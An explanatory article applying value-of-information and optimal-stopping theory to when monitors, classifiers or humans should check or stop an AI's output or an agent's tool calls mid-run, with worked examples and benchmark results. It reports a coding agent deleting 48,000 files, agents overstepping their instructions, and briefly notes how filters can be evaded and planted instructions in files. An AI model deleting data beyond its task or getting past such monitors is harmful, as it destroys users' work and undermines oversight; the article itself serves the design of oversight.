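# When an overseer should intervene during an AI's output: what value-of-computation theory says

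## What can an overseer do while an AI is still producing its output?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, produce their output piece by piece, and the companies that run them often check it as it is produced. The overseer is the person or automated system that decides whether the output may continue. It may be a filter on a chatbot's answer, a second model that examines each command a programming assistant wants to run, or the user who clicks "approve". Before the output is complete, the overseer has to decide, based on what the AI has produced so far, whether to let it continue, look more closely or step in. A closer look takes time, money or attention. According to the theory of the value of computation, a further check is worthwhile only if the improvement in the decision outweighs what the check takes.

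Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to tidy up a project. After an hour of sound work, the agent proposes to delete a folder named "old_build". The folder probably holds only files that the agent can generate again, but it might contain a link to the developer's own documents, and then the command could delete those too. SC Media UK reported a similar case in September 2026 in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (a junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another). The agent was allegedly Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and the deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. A developer who had stepped away for a few minutes would have returned too late to stop it.

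### Tokens, steps and prefixes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the tokens so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, write the response as a sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in which each token $t_i$ depends on the prompt and on $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$. An overseer who checks the output after token $i$ can use the prompt and the first $i$ tokens. Those $i$ tokens are a prefix, which is the part of an output or a run produced so far.

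An autoregressive language model does not revise text it has already written. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that an early error therefore stays in the text and carries over into what follows. Any correction the model adds later leaves the error in place. Diffusion language models, the paper's subject, are an exception because they start from noise or blanks and revise many tokens at once. Even these mostly generate long texts block by block, 256 tokens at a time in Google's Gemma Diffusion, so the overseer still sees a prefix, but it grows in larger steps.

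An agent's output includes actions as well as text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request to do something such as run a command. The software carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt contains the old one as an exact prefix, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, so a run alternates between reasoning, tool calls and observations. The run's prefix is everything up to the current step.

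Unlike ordinary text, a tool call such as a delete command does nothing until software executes it, so an overseer can check it before it runs. The documentation for Microsoft's Foundry platform lists four places where customers can put a check: the user's input, the tool call that an agent proposes, the tool's response and the final output.

### Monitors, from the cheapest to the dearest

A monitor is anything that reads a prefix and returns evidence about whether it is harmful or wrong, or will become so. The kind that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model uses to compute its next token. The simplest probes multiply the activations at each token by learned weights, average the results over the text and compare the average with a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds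 almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They tested only prompts, not outputs, and older probe designs trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model usually lack.

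The next step up in compute is a small separate model that reads the text itself. Li and colleagues built a monitor that scores each token as it appears. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its guard model, which has four billion parameters and is small by current standards, classifies each proposed tool call as one to execute, refuse or refer to a person.

A large model can reason about the case better than a small one. For the delete command, it could work out what the command would remove and whether "tidy up the project" amounts to permission. But Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every exchange could double the cost. Developers therefore often build a cascade, in which a cheap monitor decides which cases an expensive one examines. Claude Code uses a cascade in its "auto mode", where a classifier, instead of the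 user, decides whether to approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, itself a large model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

Human review is the slowest and most expensive kind of check, and in one large experiment people also missed far more dangerous commands than an automated classifier did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through, swapped one routine permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers did worse as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more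 requests. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which probably made them more careless than a developer guarding a production database, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment is a fairly good measure of how often people approve requests out of habit, which seems to be common, since Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see.

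### The possible responses

A monitor supplies a score, and the trigger is the rule that turns the score into a response. The simplest response is to let the output continue. The overseer can also check further, either by running a bigger model over the same text or by fetching a missing fact. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the project's version-control system, which shows what the command would destroy. In the example, listing the contents of "old_build" would remove most of the doubt.

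Every other option is an intervention, which changes the output under way. The mildest is steering, which alters how the model continues. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the software discards a flagged proposal before it takes effect and has the agent propose again with temporary feedback, up to a fixed number of revisions. *AgentTether* (2026), which is built to prevent failed tasks rather than harm, appends a correction to the result of a tool call so the agent reads it just before choosing its next step. Anthropic uses a similar method for safety, adding a warning to what the agent reads when a probe finds signs that a web page or file contains planted instructions.

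A blunter option is to stop the AI. The overseer can end a chatbot's answer mid-sentence, or it can block a single action and leave the agent to find another way, which is how auto mode normally works. The overseer can also use a fallback, which means switching the request to another model, usually a less capable one. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with classifiers for cyberattacks, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier fires, either before the answer begins or partway through it, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead and the user gets a notice. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead.

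Finally, the overseer can ask a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* reserves this for actions that may be reasonable but, for instance, have an irreversible effect or were authorised by someone unclear. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If Claude Code is running without a user present, auto mode ends the run instead.

### Why the moment matters

Waiting gives an overseer more evidence, but it also allows things to happen that can't be undone. With text, a reader may already have read it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for customers of Amazon's cloud service. The first holds back each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it, which delays the answer. The second sends the text immediately and scans it in the background, so inappropriate passages may appear before the filter cuts off the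 rest. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same choice, with the slower, safer setting as the default.

The stakes are higher for actions. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run, notes that one mistaken call can undo hours of correct work. Some actions are easier to reverse. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. But when a command would delete a folder that nobody has backed up, a check is far more useful just before the command runs than just after.

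An overseer that checks early has little evidence to go on. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a filter that cuts off an answer at the words "how to overdose" when the passage is about preventing overdoses. A filter can also miss harmful content if an attacker phrases the request so that the content arrives in innocent-looking words. The harm may also come later in the output. In the harmful responses that Li and colleagues collected, harmful words were spread roughly evenly from beginning to end, and fewer than half of the sentences were harmful.

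The two traditional ways to avoid judging a half-finished output are to check the prompt beforehand and to review the output once it is finished. Checking the prompt prevents any exposure to harmful output, but the overseer has to guess what the model will do, and an agent's prompt leaves out everything the agent will read as it works. Reviewing the finished output gives the overseer the most evidence, but the user has either already seen the text or had to wait for the review, and if an agent has removed files, they are already gone. Wang and colleagues compared checks before, during and after the output for chatbot safety, using small Qwen guard models with 0.6 billion parameters each to monitor GPT-4o.

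| What the guard model checked | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless content refused |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 55.7% | 26.2% |
| The prompt and the finished response | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| Each token as it appeared | 17.2% | 28.4% |

Checking the finished response stopped more attacks and refused less harmless content than checking the prompt. Checking token by token stopped the most attacks but also refused the most harmless content. This may be partly because a guard that blocks at the first suspicious token has hundreds of chances to block a single answer, rightly or wrongly. The token-by-token guard is also a separately trained model, so timing alone does not explain the gap.

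### Two errors and five costs

The last two columns of the table correspond to the two errors an overseer can make. A false alarm is an intervention on an output that would have been acceptable. A missed harm is a harmful output that the overseer allowed to continue. With a given monitor, reducing one error generally increases the other. Li and colleagues control this tradeoff with a number $k$, the count of harmful-looking tokens the system allows before it ends the answer. A higher $k$ interrupts fewer harmless answers but lets more harmful ones continue.

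Even a classifier that rarely blocks harmless actions can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let through 17% of the overstepping cases, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, then among 100,000 actions the classifier would, at the measured rates, miss 17 dangerous ones, catch 83 and block about 400 harmless ones, so more than four blocks in five would be false alarms.

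Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If it ended the session instead, and false alarms were independent, more than half of all sessions with 200 checked actions would end needlessly. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, because a missed harm might be serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

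Besides the harm itself, which includes whatever happens before an intervention takes hold, the overseer has four costs to weigh:

- compute, which ranges from almost nothing for a probe to the price of a second large model;
- delay, which can be tiny: *StateMirror* (2026), a check for faulty tool calls by coding agents (a matter of task failure, not safety), adds a median of 21.5 milliseconds, whereas a person may take an hour to answer;
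- lost usefulness, when the overseer blocks good work or a weaker model takes over;
- human attention, which wears out with use, so that each needless question makes the next answer less reliable.

Checking the contents of the "old_build" folder takes a fraction of a second and might prevent the loss of the developer's documents. Interrupting the developer takes longer, and makes sense mainly if the check leaves real doubt. If a complete backup exists, the same command may not warrant an interruption at all, even if it is just as likely to be a mistake.

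## When is a further check worth its cost?

Listing "old_build" makes sense because it might reveal the developer's documents, and the overseer would then block the command. If the overseer had already decided to block it, the listing would be just as informative but of no use. A check's value depends on the decision that follows it. Decision theorists measure that value by comparing how well the overseer can expect to do with and without the check.

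Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, introduced the measure in 1966 as the value of information. In his example, a construction company bidding for a government contract could pay to find out something first, such as what its rivals will bid. The most it should pay is the profit it expects if it finds out before bidding, minus the profit it expects if it bids without finding out.

### Why some checks are worth nothing

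Suppose the overseer must choose a decision $a$, such as letting an output continue or stopping it. How well the decision turns out depends on the true state of affairs $z$, here whether the output is harmful. Write $P(z)$ for the overseer's present probability of $z$, and $U(a,z)$ for the utility of decision $a$ in state $z$, a number that is higher the better the outcome. An overseer that decides now can expect at best

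$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_z P(z)\,U(a,z).$$

A check returns some result $e$ with probability $P(e)$, and the overseer's probabilities then become $P(z \mid e)$. An overseer that waits for the result and then picks the best decision can expect

$$V_{\text{check}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_z P(z \mid e)\,U(a,z).$$

The value of information is $V_{\text{check}} - V_{\text{now}}$, before subtracting the price of the check.

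Now let $a_0$ be the decision the overseer would make without the check. The probabilities after a check, averaged over its possible results, equal the probabilities before it, because $\sum_e P(e)P(z \mid e) = P(z)$. The expected utility of $a_0$ therefore splits into one part for each result, and the difference becomes

$$V_{\text{check}} - V_{\text{now}} = \sum_e P(e)\Big[\max_a \sum_z P(z \mid e)U(a,z) - \sum_z P(z \mid e)U(a_0,z)\Big].$$

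Each bracket compares the best decision after result $e$ with $a_0$, the decision the overseer would have made without the check. A bracket is never negative, because $a_0$ is among the options in the maximum, and it is zero whenever $a_0$ is still a best decision after $e$. The check therefore has positive value if some result with positive probability would make another decision strictly better than $a_0$, and zero value otherwise.

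A check can move the probability of harm a long way and still be worth nothing if the overseer would make the same decision regardless. For example, a check could shift the probability from 50% to either 20% or 80%, but the overseer would stop the output even at 20%.

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Good answered that a rational person can always expect to decide at least as well with free evidence as without it. Frank Ramsey had sketched the theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

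*The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, spells out a few assumptions behind the proof. One is that checking something does not change it. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier, which used it up. An overseer that tests a delete command by running it on the real folder makes the same mistake. Another assumption is that the decision maker expects to act sensibly on the result. If a reviewer clicks "approve" whatever the screen shows, as many of the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done, even an excellent analysis of the command has no value.

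### From information to computation

Howard's construction company pays for a fact it does not have. Many of an overseer's checks add more thinking but no new evidence, because a large model reads the same text that a small one has already read. Good called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic probability", and Skyrms shows that the theorem covers them if decision makers trust the process. That trust implies that their present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might end up with. An overseer can therefore value a computation in the same way as an observation.

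Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this step to 1968, when James Matheson applied Howard's idea to the analysis of decisions and Good independently proposed it for controlling a chess program's search. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which to examine and when to stop and move. Good also distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from Type II rationality, which counts them.

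In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) worked through a medical case in which thinking for too long could kill the patient. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors don't treat her at once, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. If she isn't, putting her on a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and perhaps fatal pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold $p^*$. A program estimates that probability from a network of 37 medical variables, and its bounds on the exact value narrow as it runs.

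Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected utility of computing for another $t$ seconds and then acting, minus the utility of acting now. Harm from the delay counts against computing. When no $t$ gives a positive value, the program should stop and recommend a treatment. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the range halved about every 36 seconds, and the estimate could cross $p^*$ well before the program had the exact answer. Once the entire range lies above $p^*$, a more exact figure can't change the treatment, so more computing only adds harmful delay.

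Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its general form in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. With the averaging over results written out, the formula that Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises is

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha_S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha)\big] - TC(|S|).$$

Here $S$ is a computation, $\alpha$ is the action that looks best now, and $\alpha_S$ is the action that will look best once $S$ has finished. $U$ is the utility of an action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything still uncertain, including the result of $S$. $|S|$ is the length of the computation, and $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of that much time. The ideal procedure is to keep running the computation with the highest $V(S)$ until none has a positive $V(S)$, and then take the action that looks best at that point. For an overseer, $S$ is a check and $\alpha$ is usually "let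 the output continue".

Subtracting a single penalty for delay assumes that the delay does the same harm whichever action follows and whatever the true state is. This is roughly true when software holds a command until the check is done. It is false for the woman in intensive care, because delay harms her only if she needs the ventilator, and for a filter that scans text the user is already reading.

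Game-playing programs gave the theory an early test. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a program for the board game Othello decides which positions to examine. Let $u$ be the estimated value of its current best move, and let $p(x)$ be the probability density that a computation changes the estimate for some other move to $x$. The expected benefit of the computation is

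$$\int_u^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-u)\,dx.$$

Only values of $x$ above $u$ count, because only those would make the program switch moves. If the computation can't raise the other move's value above $u$, the integral is zero and the program skips that branch. Russell played the program against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which he set to look six moves ahead. The program won six games to two while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but the 60-fold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

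These programs estimated the value of each computation as if they had to move straight after it, rather than considering every possible sequence of computations, as the ideal procedure would. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that this assumption does not hold in general, even though their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search. The same problem arises for an overseer that can make several checks in a row, but the assumption is true when only one check is available.

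### A worked example

Suppose letting a harmful output continue causes a loss of 1,000 units, stopping an output causes a loss of 10 whether or not it is harmful, and running a check causes a loss of 0.5. The check flags 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is harmful, given the prefix so far.

Let $p$ be the probability of harm. Without a check, letting the output continue has an expected loss of $1000p$, and stopping it has a loss of 10. The two are equal at $p = 0.01$, so the overseer should stop the output whenever $p$ is above 1%.

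With a check, the overseer stops the output if the check flags it and otherwise lets it continue. It pays 0.5 for the check. It pays 10 whenever the check flags the output, which happens with probability $0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$. It also pays 1,000 if the output is harmful and the check misses it, with probability $0.1p$. The expected cost is

$$0.5 + 10\,[\,0.9p + 0.05(1-p)\,] + 1000(0.1p) = 1 + 108.5p.$$

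Checking is better than continuing without a check when $1 + 108.5p < 1000p$, which means $p > 1/891.5$, or about 0.11%. It is better than stopping without a check when $1 + 108.5p < 10$, which means $p < 9/108.5$, or about 8.3%. The overseer should check when $p$ is between these two values.

| Probability of harm | Continue unchecked | Stop unchecked | Check, then follow the result | Best choice |
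|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 10 | 1.05 | Continue |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 10 | 1.54 | Check |
| 1% | 10.00 | 10 | 2.09 | Check |
| 5% | 50.00 | 10 | 6.43 | Check |
| 20% | 200.00 | 10 | 22.70 | Stop |

At a probability of 0.5%, an overseer without the check does best to continue, at an expected cost of 5. With the check, the expected cost is about 1.54, so the net gain is about 3.46, or seven times the cost of the check. The net gain is largest, at about 7.9, when the probability is exactly 1%, because continuing and stopping then have the same expected cost without the check.

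By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.5% to about 8.3%, which matches the upper end of the band only by coincidence. If the check doesn't flag the output, the probability drops to about 0.05%. At this prior, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, but the check is still well worth running because the loss is 10 for stopping a safe output and 1,000 for missing a harmful one.

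The example also shows when a check has zero value. If the probability of harm before the check is below about 0.056%, even a flag leaves it under 1%, so the overseer would let the output continue anyway. If it is above about 8.8%, an output that the check does not flag is still more than 1% likely to be harmful, so the overseer would stop it anyway. Outside those limits, even a free check isn't worth running. The check's cost of 0.5 narrows the range in which it is worth running to between 0.11% and 8.3%.

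If an output has a 20% probability of harm, the check would move that probability to either 82% or 2.6%. On average, this removes about 0.44 bits of uncertainty, well over half of the total. At a probability of 0.5%, the same check removes less than 0.02 bits. Yet the check is worth nothing at 20%, while at 0.5% it is worth almost 4 before subtracting its price. An overseer that sends the outputs it is least sure about to the expensive monitor would therefore often spend money on the wrong outputs.

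With other numbers, write $L$ for the cost of a missed harm, $s$ for the cost of stopping, $c$ for the price of the check, $h$ for the share of harmful outputs it flags and $f$ for the share of safe ones. The same algebra says to check when

$$\frac{c + sf}{hL - s(h-f)} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{s(1-f) - c}{(1-h)L + s(h-f)},$$

provided that the left side is smaller than the right. A dearer check narrows the band from both ends. At a price of 5, the overseer should check only between about 0.6% and 4.1%, and at any price above about 8.4 it should never check at all. A perfect check, with $h = 1$ and $f = 0$, would be worth 0.5 at any probability from about 0.05% to 95%. So the upper limit of 8.3% comes almost entirely from the one harmful output in ten that this check misses.

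The value of a perfect check is an upper bound on the value of any real one. At a probability of 0.5%, a perfect check would cut the expected cost from 5 to 0.05, because the overseer would stop only the harmful outputs, so no check can be worth more than 4.95. An overseer can rule out any check that costs more than that without working out how accurate it is. Hay and colleagues proved that when every computation costs the same, the best policy makes, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here that limit is 4.95 divided by 0.5, or 9.9, so the best policy would average fewer than ten checks.

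### Checking what an agent remembers

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the theory to agents that carry stored facts from one session to the next. It begins with a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent may as well use the address for routine documents, but before sending something valuable it should confirm the address, and decline if it can't. The stored fact is the same in both cases, so a score based on the fact alone can't determine when the agent should check.

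Suppose the stored fact is wrong with probability $p$. Acting on a wrong fact costs $\theta$, declining to act costs $\kappa$ and a check costs $c$. Wang and colleagues prove that as $\theta$ grows, the best choice goes from proceeding to verifying to abstaining, with thresholds $\theta_1 \le \theta_2$ between them. Write $p^-$ for the probability that the fact is wrong after a check has contradicted it, and $p^+$ for the probability that it is wrong after a check has confirmed it. Then

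$$\frac{\kappa}{p^-} \le \theta_1 \le \theta_2 \le \frac{\kappa}{p^+}.$$

The agent would go ahead below $\kappa/p^-$ even if the check contradicted the fact, and would decline above $\kappa/p^+$ even if the check confirmed it. The check is useless in both cases because it can't change the decision, as proved above. If $c$ is too large, the middle region disappears and the agent should never verify.

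The proof uses a check that is equally reliable in both directions, but the check from the worked example behaves the same way. If the probability of harm is fixed at 0.5% and the cost of a missed harm, $\theta$, varies, the expected cost is $0.005\theta$ for continuing and $1.0425 + 0.0005\theta$ for checking. The overseer should continue without checking when $\theta$ is below about 232, check when it is between there and about 17,900, and stop without checking when it is higher.

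An imperfect check loses its value when the stakes are highest, even though people are usually most careful then. It misses a fixed share of harmful outputs, so once a single miss would do enough harm, even a clean result can't justify going ahead. A more reliable check stays useful at higher stakes. A perfect check is worth running however high the stakes are, as long as $c$ is less than $(1-p)\kappa$, the loss the agent expects to avoid by not declining needlessly.

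The paper also shows that a check should not be scored by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the action the agent has proposed. Scored that way, a check never has a positive value, because the average risk of a fixed action is the same after a check as before it, which leaves only the cost of the check. In the worked example, the expected cost of continuing at 0.5% is 5. The check flags about 5.4% of outputs, for which continuing would cost about 83 on average, and clears the rest, for which it would cost about 0.53. Weighted by how often each happens, these come to 4.5 and 0.5, which again add up to 5. The check saves money only because the overseer stops the outputs it flags.

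Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a gate between an agent and its tools (AMV stands for action-conditioned memory verification). When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate identifies the facts the action relies on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then runs the check with the highest positive net value and recalculates after each result. When no check has positive net value, the gate either lets the action proceed or abstains. If a check shows that a needed fact is false, the agent has to plan again.

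They tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent sends messages and changes phone settings. After the agent had stored its facts, the researchers secretly changed some of them or made some of the checks unreliable. The harms included failed tasks, messages to the wrong person and broken policies, so the test measured task failure as much as safety. They mainly compared the gate with a static version that has the same information but doesn't revise its choice of checks as results come in.

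| Policy | Harmful actions the gate passed | Average cost of checks | Cases where an approved action ran | Tasks completed | Harm from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Static choice of checks | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

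AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than the static version's, and neither version let a harmful action through or blocked a safe one. Checking everything cost the most and still let many harmful actions through, because that policy didn't account for the remaining risk before going ahead. A separate test kept the action and the stored facts fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At high loss, it let no harmful action through, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss let one through in 64.2% of all cases, or nearly every case where the proposed action was harmful.

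The zero in the table leaves out the 6.25% of cases in which the agent had misunderstood the task or proposed the wrong action. Overall, harmful actions occurred in 7.03% of runs, slightly more than with the static version. Coverage was 44.17%, so no approved action ran in more than half of the cases. The gate abstained in 24%, and in about 32% the run ended without an action after the agent had received the result of a check. Not acting was often right, because two-thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful. But harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, and the gate may not do as well there.

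The harm measure is also a little hard to interpret. With no checks, 68% of runs completed the task and 69% included a harmful action, so more than a third must have done both.

Results were weaker in two other tests. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, the saving on checks rose to 58.9%, but completed tasks fell from 74.79% to 70.16% and overall harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%. The researchers also tested the core of the gate in AppWorld, another simulated environment. There it cut the cost of checks by 21.3% compared with the static version, but let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases. It completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the static version and 35.5% with no checks. AppWorld had only 100 tasks, so the differences between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

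The gate's performance depended heavily on how many checks ahead it looked and how it estimated the chance that each fact was wrong. In some cases, two checks could change the decision together but neither could alone. On the data used for tuning, a gate that valued one check at a time let only 17% of safe actions proceed, and looking two checks ahead raised that to 100%. The researchers fitted the estimates of error to past cases. When they used the raw confidence scores instead, the same gate made no checks and passed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost as many as with no gate.

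## Should the overseer act now or wait for more of the output?

In the worked example, the overseer had to make its final decision right after the check. An overseer that watches a stream can also let the AI produce one more token or step and then look again. Waiting gives the overseer new evidence, but if the output is harmful, it also lets some of the harm through.

Choosing when to act on a process that is still unfolding is an optimal stopping problem. The usual way to solve one is backward induction, which starts from the last step. The best decision there is easy to find because there is nothing left to wait for. Once we know the value of each possible situation at the last step, we can find the best decision one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

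### Stop, check or wait

Let $p$ be the present probability that the output is harmful, and let $V_t(p)$ be the lowest expected cost that the overseer can achieve from step $t$ onwards. Then

$$V_t(p) = \min\big\{\, s,\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[V_t(p')],\;\; \ell_t\,p + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p'')] \,\big\}.$$

Stopping incurs a loss of $s$. Checking incurs a loss of $c$ and changes the probability that the output is harmful from $p$ to $p'$, after which the overseer faces the same choice again. Waiting incurs an expected loss of $\ell_t\,p$, where $\ell_t$ is the harm that a harmful output does during the next step. The evidence from that step changes the probability to $p''$. Once the output is complete, $V$ is zero, because there is no more harm to prevent. If repeating a check would reveal nothing new, $V_t$ must also depend on which checks the overseer has already run.

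This example uses the same check as the worked example and the same costs of 1,000 for a harmful output, 10 for stopping and 0.5 for checking. Suppose that a harmful output would do 100 of its 1,000 units of harm in the next step, and that during that step a probe fires with probability 60% if the output is harmful and 5% if it is safe. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the overseer can run the check only once, either now or after the next step, and then follows the result.

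| Probability of harm | Stop now | Continue to the end | Check now | Wait one step, then choose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.57 | Wait |
| 1% | 10 | 10.00 | 2.09 | 2.89 | Check |
| 5% | 10 | 50.00 | 6.43 | 8.67 | Check |
| 20% | 10 | 200.00 | 22.70 | 30.00 | Stop |

At 0.1%, waiting is the best option because the overseer then runs the check only if the probe fires, which happens about one time in twenty. At 1%, waiting adds one unit of expected harm, and the overseer would usually run the check anyway. Checking immediately becomes better than waiting at about 0.23%. The one-shot rule recommended a check from 0.11% upwards, so in this example waiting replaces an immediate check between 0.11% and about 0.23%.

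The result depends heavily on $\ell_t$. If the next step is the command that deletes "old_build", all 1,000 units of harm could occur in that step. Waiting then means letting the command run, so the one-shot rule applies unchanged.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a similar recursion for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through, which is a matter of task failure, not safety. Let $b$ be the probability that the small model will succeed, $q$ the probability that the stronger one would, $\gamma$ the price of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $\kappa$ the price of each further step. A myopic rule compares handing over now with finishing the task, and hands over at step $t$ of $T$ when

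$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}.$$

If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold at the last step is 80%. The myopic rule leaves out the option of continuing for a while and handing over later, so an overseer who follows it can hand over too soon. Shaikh proves that the best policy also compares $b$ with a threshold, but uses a different threshold at each step. The overseer can compute these thresholds by backward induction before the model starts work.

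Waiting has value here even though it doesn't change $b$ on average. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if the stock's expected price tomorrow is its price today, because the holder can respond to the actual price. Similarly, an overseer who waits can respond to the next piece of evidence. In Shaikh's test on two real coding models, handing over partway through an answer beat deciding after a complete answer at the same cost. The test used one constant threshold, so it doesn't show how much the full recursion would add.

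*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model should stop reasoning and answer, where the reward is accuracy minus a small penalty $\lambda$ for each token. It proves that even the best constant threshold on the probability of a correct answer can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward from optimal stopping. Such a threshold treats two unfinished pieces of reasoning the same if they are equally likely to give the right answer now, even when only one of them is about to improve.

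Shaikh's result is consistent with this because it assumes that the signals are independent given whether the model will succeed. Under that assumption, $b$ and the number of steps left are all the overseer needs to know about the future. Real prefixes contain other relevant information, such as what the agent is about to do. The probability of harm can be the same whether an agent is about to list the contents of "old_build" or delete the folder, but waiting will settle the overseer's doubt harmlessly in the first case and may be disastrous in the second.

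### Two checks that are useless alone

In the earlier example of an output with a 20% probability of harm, a single check was worthless because even a clean result left the probability at 2.6%, and the overseer should stop anything above 1%. If the overseer can also run a second check that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, two clean results lower the probability to about 0.28%, and the overseer should let the output continue.

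The best plan is to run one check, stop if it flags the output, and otherwise run the other. This plan has an expected loss of 5.65, made up of 0.89 from running the checks, 2.76 from stopping and 2.00 from missed harms. Stopping at once has a loss of 10. But an overseer following a myopic rule values the first check as if they had to make a final decision right after it. Valued that way, the check adds 0.5 to the loss and can't change the decision, so the overseer never runs it and never learns how much the two checks could help together.

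The saving depends on the errors being independent. If the same model reads the same text twice, it will tend to make the same mistake twice, so a second clean result adds little.

A myopic rule can also choose the wrong first check. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a robot in front of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it descends or jumps.

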